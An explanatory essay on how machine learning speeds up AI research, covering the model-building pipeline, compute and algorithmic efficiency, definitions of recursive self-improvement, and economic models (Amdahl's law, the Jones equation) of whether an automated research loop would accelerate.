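# How machine learning speeds up the development of machine learning

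## How machine learning systems are built, and where they can help build the next one

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it follows. Engineers set up a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers until the program does well on examples. The chatbots and coding tools of the 2020s are built on large language models, which engineers make by running this procedure on trillions of words of text. Making one takes researchers, engineers, data, and buildings full of specialised chips. AI research, in the broad sense, is all the research and engineering work that produces better AI systems, from preparing data to writing training code and testing the result.

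AI companies now give part of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor and a computer to run programs on, that works through a task in many steps without a person's input at each one. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas of their own. According to the primer, people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, assumes, without arguing the point, that much of AI research is software engineering, such as optimising programs, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces.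 If so, agents that are good at coding can do much of that research.

### From raw data to a product

Work on a model begins with data. Developers gather web pages, books and computer code, then remove duplicates and spam. Careful developers also remove the questions from any test they plan to use later. There is too much text for people to read, but a language model can grade a sample of pages for quality, and a small program that needs little computing power can learn from those grades and filter the rest. Models also write training material. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck spoke of the previous model helping to generate data for the next. People still decide how much code to include relative to law or medicine, and which sources the company has the right to use.

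The team must also choose an architecture, which determines how the parameters combine to turn an input into an output, and a training method, which determines how training adjusts them. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms, including some that help train the models it runs on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests from first principles that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, which is a reason to expect that deeper redesigns will stay largely with researchers, as they do now. An engineer can check a faster version of an existing routine in minutes by comparing its output and running time with the original's. A new architecture may look good in a small model but disappoint in a large one, and testing it in a large one takes many chips.

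Teams experiment at small scale first. They train many small models, changing one thing at a time, and fit a curve to the results to predict how a bigger model would perform. An AI agent can write the code for such an experiment, run it overnight and chart the results. Researchers decide which results to believe and which ideas deserve a more expensive trial.

The large run, which developers call pretraining, comes next. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across the whole collection, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Chips fail and programs hang during the run. An agent can trace a crash through the logs and repair the code, but the company's managers should decide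 whether to commit its chips to one design for that long.

A pretrained model continues text, so developers use post-training to teach it to answer questions and complete tasks. They show it worked examples and also have it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt with software tests, the known answer to a calculation, or a human rating. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Other models can write the practice tasks and grade the attempts, but people must decide what deserves a high score, which is often hard outside mathematics and code.

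The next step is evaluation, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Agents can run the tests and search the records of each attempt for signs of cheating, but someone has to judge what a good score means. Charles Foster of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, told Transformer that there was "a big gap" between one benchmark of short, self-contained tasks and what AI research would require.

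Last, the company deploys the model, or runs it for customers. Agents can make the serving software faster. People decide whether and when a model goes ahead, and they sometimes choose to wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to an Associated Press story that WSOC-TV ran as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

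### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Compute, the field's word for computing power, has three main uses. Training compute produces the final model, experiment compute is used to test ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, either for paying customers or for agents working inside the company.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. "Experiments" here includes all training that did not directly shape the parameters of a public product, such as training a large model that the company never released. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute companies use for their own research.

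Developers can improve a model by using more training compute or by using compute more efficiently, which is measured by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result needs half the compute. They estimate that by 2026, matching OpenAI's GPT-2 took 1/700 of the training compute it took in 2019. Efficiency at that level of capability therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months.

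GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and estimates for modern models disagree. In one of the estimates the economists collect, pretraining alone becomes three times more efficient each year. Two others, which count every stage of training, put the yearly gain at 3.5 times and 10 times, which means efficiency doubles in roughly seven months and in under four. Another study puts the yearly gain in pretraining at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, so there may be no single rate. Recent years are the hardest to measure because developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

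### Measuring progress

The most direct measure of pretraining is the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over a text the model has never seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and in late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed it as a common standard. The figures are comparable only between models that use the same test text and split it into tokens in the same way. Microsoft made its result comparable by using OpenAI's test text, and its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819.

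Loss leaves out everything that happens in post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI concedes that its test text was small, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Pachocki also reports that groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems began once the loss reached about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts it shows that the lower loss caused the results, since everything at these companies tends to improve at once.

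A capabilities index measures progress by testing finished models. The best models soon score near 100% on a single benchmark, which then no longer separates them, so an index combines many benchmarks, old and new, into one score per model. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and each model has a capability *C*, and a model's score is assumed to rise along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* grows. Fitting all the known scores together gives the values of *C* and *D*, even for models that never took the same tests. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The zero point and unit size are conventions, so a ten-point gain does not mean that a model is 10% more capable, but a faster rise than last year's does mean faster progress on the included benchmarks. Another common measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long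 a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

Uplift is the ratio of what a person or team gets done with AI to what they get done without it. A team with an uplift of 2 in writing code may have a much smaller uplift in research as a whole, and the pace of AI progress may increase even less, since it also depends on chips and data.

### Assistance, automation, feedback, acceleration

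Discussions of AI that builds AI conflate four ideas. The most modest is AI assistance, in which people run the work and AI systems do parts of it, sometimes large ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development on models. The Los Angeles Times, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), explained that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervised, which still counts as assistance.

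Full automation of AI research means that no human needs to take part. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish what AI could do from what companies let it do. They call research *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still keep its researchers because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

A feedback loop exists as soon as better AI systems do more or better AI research, which produces still better AI systems. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, described it in three steps: there is a number that is smaller for better models, clever ideas can make it smaller, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. None of these steps requires removing humans from the research. This kind of feedback is old, since most technologies contribute in some way to their own improvement. For example,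 engineers use computers to design computer chips.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. It depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, and full automation does not guarantee it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably". If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a laboratory with no humans in it could take six months to double efficiency, eight months to double it again and eleven months for the doubling after that. Self-sustaining acceleration is also possible without full automation. The definition counts human staff as an outside input, so a company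 with a constant headcount could see progress speed up while people were still doing part of the work.

"Recursive self-improvement" has been used to describe nearly all of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase in writings from 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. Researchers at METR sorted its recent uses in a short note. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the yearly percentage gain rises. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, use it to mean a system that improves itself fully autonomously.

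Official and press usage of "recursive self-improvement" is split as well. AISI ties the term to full automation, as did the Associated Press when it reported the British prime minister's warning that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer". RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, a much lower bar. A group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions requires that an improvement outlast the task and pass to successor systems, which rules out a chatbot that corrects its own answer. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* describes the group's five stages of autonomy, which range from a system that carries out improvement procedures designed by engineers to one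 that keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves.

People who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that a kind of it had been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. No one has shown that it has begun anywhere by AISI's definition, and Sarma and colleagues find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The METR researchers stopped using the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

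### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Let *p* be the share of the working time that the affected part took before, and let that part now go *s* times faster. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

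speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Share of the work affected | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 5.3 times faster. If that 90% became instantaneous, the whole process would be ten times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before.

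The share *p* is a share of time, which is easy to confuse with the share of code written by AI that companies report. If writing code fills 30% of a researcher's week and AI cuts that time to zero, the week's work goes about 1.4 times as fast. The formula also assumes that the parts of the work follow one another and that the mix of work stays the same. In practice, people do more of the tasks that AI has made quicker, such as extra charts or side experiments that they would once have skipped. A team that asks how long its present output would have taken without AI will overstate its gain, because it will count the full time that these extras would have taken.

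The same sum applies to the compute used in training. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts whose compute adds up, so that overall efficiency *A* satisfies 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. If AI improves only the second part, *A* can approach *A*₁ but never exceed it. Progress speeds up and then stalls, unless AI starts to help with the first part too. Some parts also have their own limits. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

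In AI research today, the work that AI does not speed up consists of human judgement about what to try and what to believe, and waiting for experiments to finish. Faster coding shortens neither. The cap on the overall speedup disappears only at *p* = 1, when AI speeds up every part of the work and the whole goes *s* times faster. Automating the last few per cent of the work can therefore add more speed than all the earlier automation did.

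## The argument that learning machines remove human limits on the pace of research

As long as part of AI research moves at human speed, that part limits the pace of the whole. The argument for much faster progress is that learning machines can, in time, take over the human-speed parts too. It has four premises:

1. Research goes no faster than it does largely because researchers are few, take years to train, and can only read, say and do so much in a day.
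2. A skill that a machine has learned escapes those limits. Anyone with enough chips can copy it at once, run many copies day and night, and apply it to more data than a person could read.
3. Designing learning machines is itself a skill that machines can learn.
4. Each improvement in the machines speeds up the search for the next improvement by more than that search gets harder.

AI research is a special case because a machine that learned to design learning machines would speed up the field that produced it, whereas one that learned chemistry would speed up chemistry but not machine learning.

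### Turing, Good and Domingos

The mathematician Alan Turing made part of this argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He disputed the common claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". He proposed building a machine that could learn from experience and then educating it, with a teacher pressing one key for pleasure and another for pain. Once this worked, he expected machines to overtake people before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

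In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) predicted that after the first ultraintelligent machine, such machines would design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would by definition be better at it than people are, and the prediction rests mostly on this definition. Good thought that the machines of his own day were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination. The intelligence explosion he predicted starts only once machines have both advantages, and he did not describe what would happen before then.

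Half a century later, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar case for machine learning in particular in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). He wrote that machine learning "automates automation itself" because it produces programs from data, and that without it programmers become the bottleneck. A learning program a few hundred lines long can produce a program with millions of lines, and can do it again for the next problem.

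Domingos also called machine learning "a technology that builds itself", which was too strong for 2015. A learning algorithm can produce a spam filter, but the filter cannot produce a better learning algorithm. By his own account, people were inventing hundreds of new learning algorithms every year.

### How far people limit the pace

Each new researcher has to be educated from scratch, which takes about twenty years. Domingos cites a McKinsey estimate that by 2018 the United States alone would be short of 140,000 to 190,000 machine-learning experts. A scientist may come up with and test a few hundred hypotheses in a lifetime. Papers appear faster than anyone can read them, and repeating an experiment is often easier than finding the paper that reported it. Researchers have to share what they know through speech and writing, which is slow. They also need sleep, and a forty-hour week is less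 than a quarter of the 168 hours a computer could work.

It is less clear how much these limits hold back AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, consider the reverse of automation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of the speed.

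That seems right, but adding workers doesn't necessarily help as much as losing them hurts. A bakery that lost nine of its ten bakers would sell far less bread, but ninety extra bakers would add little if it had only one oven. AI companies have a limited supply of chips for experiments, and extra researchers would have to share them. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form: people are one of the main limits on AI research, and more research labour would help until something else ran short.

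### What copying changes

The skill of a trained model is in its parameters. Training may take months, but a second copy is ready as soon as someone loads the parameters onto more chips. Human professionals cannot copy their skills this way. For example, a surgeon who has spent fifteen years learning an operation cannot pass that skill on to a thousand colleagues in a day.

Learned skills can also cover more material than people can. Domingos gives an example from astronomy. Edwin Hubble discovered galaxies by poring over photographic plates, but nobody could go through a modern survey of half a billion objects that way. A program called SKICAT learned from objects that people had labelled on plates and could then classify objects too faint for people to label.

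Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make a mistake that at least one of a thousand people with different training would probably notice. Someone also has to check the results. Domingos describes Adam, a laboratory robot in Manchester that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, designed and carried out experiments, and analysed the results. Human scientists independently checked Adam's conclusions before believing them. Domingos expected robots to check each other's work eventually. Until people trust robots to do that, the speed at which people can check results limits how useful the extra copies are.

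### Millions of researchers on one company's chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could run enough AI systems to match the work of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems have reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems.

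The calculation, in the paper's supplement, is one division. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. To find how many tokens make up a day of research, Chan and colleagues use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So:

researchers = 10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million

The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, because it allows for the possibility that the token count per working day is ten times too high or too low. "At least millions" refers to the bottom of that range.

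The figure of 10¹³ covers all of OpenAI's inference compute, much of which serves customers. If the company gave 1% of it to research, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers. If expert-level systems also cost ten times as much to run as today's, it would fall to 20,000, which is still a large research staff. The same two corrections would reduce the low estimate to 2,000 researchers, no more than a leading company has now. The benchmark figure is also only a rough approximation of a day of expert work, because it counts what models wrote while attempting the tasks, whether or not they did them as well as an expert.

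The size of the workforce is also a poor guide to how much it would achieve. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, that some valuable work is hard to split up, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. In February 2026 Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gave a lower forecast, expecting the effective workforce of each leading company to grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

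How fast such a workforce could grow may matter more than its starting size. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply it a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Their calculation uses a finding that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between eight months and a little over two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so better software alone would take longer.

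MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), make a similar argument about research as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Fast growth from a small base is easy to overlook at first. Suppose people supply 100 units of research labour, growing by 4% a year, and machines supply 1 unit, growing tenfold each year. The total rises by 13% in the first year and 83% in the second, and becomes more than five times as large in the third.

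This sum assumes that a unit of machine labour can fully replace a unit of human labour, which is the point most in dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments to speed up much less. AI research resembles both groups, since it is almost entirely digital but its experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

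### Whether machines can learn to design learning machines

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies may automate their own research before most other work. The work happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work, and the expertise to use it.

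Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, described the main disagreement in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Some people see today's leading systems as pattern-matchers that work from what has come before and are badly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires. Others think these systems have absorbed enough human ideas to prototype and evaluate new designs quickly, including designs very different from themselves.

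The disagreement matters less if better AI does not require such leaps. Zittrain accepts that faster computation and more memory for existing designs might be enough. Much of the progress in algorithmic efficiency may also have come from modest improvements, which a system could find by trying many variations. That approach works less well for new architectures, because testing each one takes many chips.

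Another difficulty Zittrain raises is deciding what counts as "better". A machine can search for a program that runs faster, because speed can be measured, but it is much harder to specify what would make a successor better in general. Developers could ask each new system to refine the definition, but after a few generations the systems might be very different from anything their first designers had in mind.

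### Acceleration before full automation

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued that people can expect AI progress to accelerate without first settling whether machines can do all of AI research. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was a leading model, she objected to a two-phase picture of AI progress. In the first phase, people do all the research and progress is steady until they build a machine that is better than any human at everything. In the second, the machine takes over the research and the pace jumps.

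Cotra expects a more gradual process. Researchers first hand a small fraction of their work to language models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers hand over more, and the generation after that arrives sooner still. Systems could eventually take over all the work, but by then progress might already be far faster. Cotra concludes that people who forecast AI milestones assuming humans will do all the research should predict earlier dates.

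Her evidence at the time was anecdotal. Several researchers had told her that language models made them meaningfully more productive, and she knew of one who put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. The outage story shows that the tool was useful to that person, but it provides little evidence about the pace of the field.

Cotra's version does not depend on Good's ultraintelligent machine, which makes it easier to defend and to test. If she is right, some acceleration should be measurable while people still do much of the work. However, she makes her conclusion conditional on the process running through enough rounds without meeting a fundamental obstacle. Handing over more work in each round may also not make each round faster, since the remaining work may be getting harder.

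### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Good assumes the fourth premise when he writes "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues object that even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each improvement made the next one harder to find.

This possibility is worth taking seriously. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, researchers have needed substantially more labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress, because they found the easiest improvements first.

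The usual reply is that in those fields the extra labour had to come from outside. Better wheat does not produce more plant breeders, whereas better AI systems would enlarge their own research workforce, so each discovery would supply some of the labour needed for the next, harder one. Neither the objection nor the reply can settle whether it would supply enough, because that depends on how much labour each discovery adds and how much the next one requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, likewise identifies the key issue in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013) as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by putting its gains back into improving itself.

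Chan and colleagues read the limited data as favouring acceleration after full automation, if nothing else runs short. The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

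### Iron, railways and computer chips

Critics of the argument can also point to history. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the rails and equipment for building more railways, and engineers at photocopier companies use photocopiers. These technologies helped produce more or better versions of themselves, but none of them set off runaway growth or improvement.

Computer chips are the closest comparison. In *Machine learning as an innovation accelerator*, a post on a personal blog, Stewart argues that engineers working with pencil and paper would have improved processors by about the same amount each year, but that computing power grew exponentially because engineers actually used the latest processors to design the next ones. Such feedback can be very powerful, but hardware is also one of the fields in which steady progress took more and more researchers,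 so the chips did not sustain that growth by themselves.

In November 2026 Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, proposed two terms for how a technology contributes to its own development. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball regards weak recursion as the historical norm and knows of no case of strong recursion. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion inside AI companies, on a large and quickly growing scale, but almost none of strong recursion, because people there probably still specify most of the tasks. He does not think weak recursion is harmless, and expects it could soon raise AI capabilities faster than ever before.

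Even people do not meet Ball's standard for strong recursion. Each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, but parents do not design their children's brains. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, between knowledge, including methods of finding it, and the process that builds the mind. Natural selection built the human brain, and science has added to what people know without redesigning the brain. Programmers build an AI system, but Yudkowsky argued that at some point the system could take over that job.

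The best reply to the historical comparison is that AI may do more of the work of improving itself than earlier technologies did. A better photocopier saves its designers a little office work, but designing a photocopier involves hardly any copying. Iron tools made smiths more productive, but smiths still had to do the forging. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ because it can replace people on a growing share of research tasks, so that each advance in software speeds up more of the research process than the last.

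If the share of research done by AI stops growing at half, research can at most double its pace, and AI will resemble earlier technologies. If the share keeps growing, the comparison with those technologies becomes less and less informative. Ball's two terms do not reflect this change, because they depend on whether the technology works on its own. A company in which AI did 90% of the research while people chose the goals would still be an example of weak recursion, even if its research went several times as fast as it would without AI.

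## Economic models of when the loop speeds up by itself

Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues about whether an AI research workforce would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of its work. Economists have an equation for comparing these two effects, and applying it to AI reduces much of the disagreement to the values of a few numbers.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of long-run growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, writing *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for research labour:

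rate of improvement = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The rate of improvement is the amount *A* gains per unit of time, and the sign ^ means "to the power of". Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the gain as a proportion of what has already been reached:

growth rate = *L*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast.

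The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, removing duplicate pages from the training data was an easy gain for language models, but it can only be made once. After efficiency doubles, the same staff can increase it at only 76% of the earlier growth rate if β is 0.4, or 57% if β is 0.8.

With a constant staff and a positive β, growth therefore keeps slowing down. A field can keep growing at a steady rate only if its staff grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems, which happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

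*r* = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of labour

This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If a field's research effort doubles every twelve months and its efficiency doubles every eight months, *r* is 1.5. Economists can therefore estimate *r* from two historical growth rates without knowing λ and β separately.

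### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If new software halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Labour is then proportional to efficiency, and replacing *L* with a constant times *A* gives:

growth rate = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, even though no human is slowing the research down. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals.

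As an illustration, suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Doubling efficiency doubles the automated workforce, which on its own would make progress 1.52 times as fast. If β is 0.4, the harder problems reduce that to 1.52 × 0.76 = 1.15 times as fast. Each doubling then takes about 13% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 5.2 months. If β is 0.8, progress is only 1.52 × 0.57 = 0.87 times as fast. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the second takes about 6.9 months.

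| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) | Months needed if β = 0.8 (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| First ten together | 35 | 121 |

The first few doublings look much alike in the two cases, so telling them apart would require good measurements. But ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take one laboratory just under three years and the other about ten.

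Efficiency gains add labour most directly when finished models need less compute to run, because the same chips can then run more copies. Most estimates of *r*, however, use training efficiency, which lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips but does not directly give it more copies. Chan and colleagues treat greater capability as equivalent to more copies by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

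### Estimates of *r*

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied the chess program Stockfish, which has an unusually detailed development record. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing speed, counting about 99 Elo rating points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform. Their estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests that a chess program improving itself would probably slow down. But the number of automated tests is a poor measure of research labour, and a chess program resembles a language model much less than its developers' methods might suggest.

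In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers across several fields, and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster. The efficiency estimates vary widely. The training compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, they cite a doubling time of about eight months for training efficiency, and an informal estimate that the cost of running the models halves every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency.

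That choice has a large effect on *r*. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, report that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate of labour growth, a doubling time of eight months gives an *r* of 1.2, six months gives 1.6, and 3.6 months gives 2.7.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts his own estimate beside the published ones, including one by Davidson and Houlden from 2025:

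| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

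Some of the ranges are 90% intervals and others are 95% intervals. Ho and Whitfill also studied a third subfield of AI, where the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Their central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Most central estimates favour acceleration, but nearly all of the ranges include values at which the loop would fade.

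The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields and everyone who did not publish. Most estimates ignore post-training, so they may understate progress. They also come from years when companies were using more and more computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, *r* would be lower than the historical figures when the stock of chips is fixed.

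### From *r* to a tenfold acceleration

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast a fully automated loop might accelerate. Averaging the central estimates for the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress would become ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. These would take about 17 months in total if the first takes 4.5 months, which is their figure for current software progress.

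The 17-month estimate depends on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Normally λ represents researchers duplicating each other's work, which would make progress less than twice as fast. Tadepalli limits λ to at most 1. With the same *r*, setting λ to 1 lengthens the estimate to about 23 months, and setting it to 0.6 lengthens it to about three years. Progress still accelerates in all these cases, because *r* determines whether it speeds up or slows down. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is harder to estimate.

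The calculation also depends on *r* staying at its starting level while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1, since computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. If *r* stayed high for only three doublings, their figures would imply a pace a little more than twice today's. On the other hand, they start from today's pace, so they leave out any sudden gain from a much larger automated workforce.

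### Measuring the loop before full automation

No company has automated all of its research, so it would be more useful to know how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues break its strength into three factors. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability > 1

The factors correspond to the steps of the loop. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1%, each round produces a larger percentage increase than the last.

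The return to research is the same ratio as *r*, except that research effort includes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1. They take algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments to be tripling each year, so efficiency and effort have been growing at the same rate.

For the second factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define capability as *e*^ECI and estimate a value of about 6.5 by comparing models' scores with their training compute. This means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

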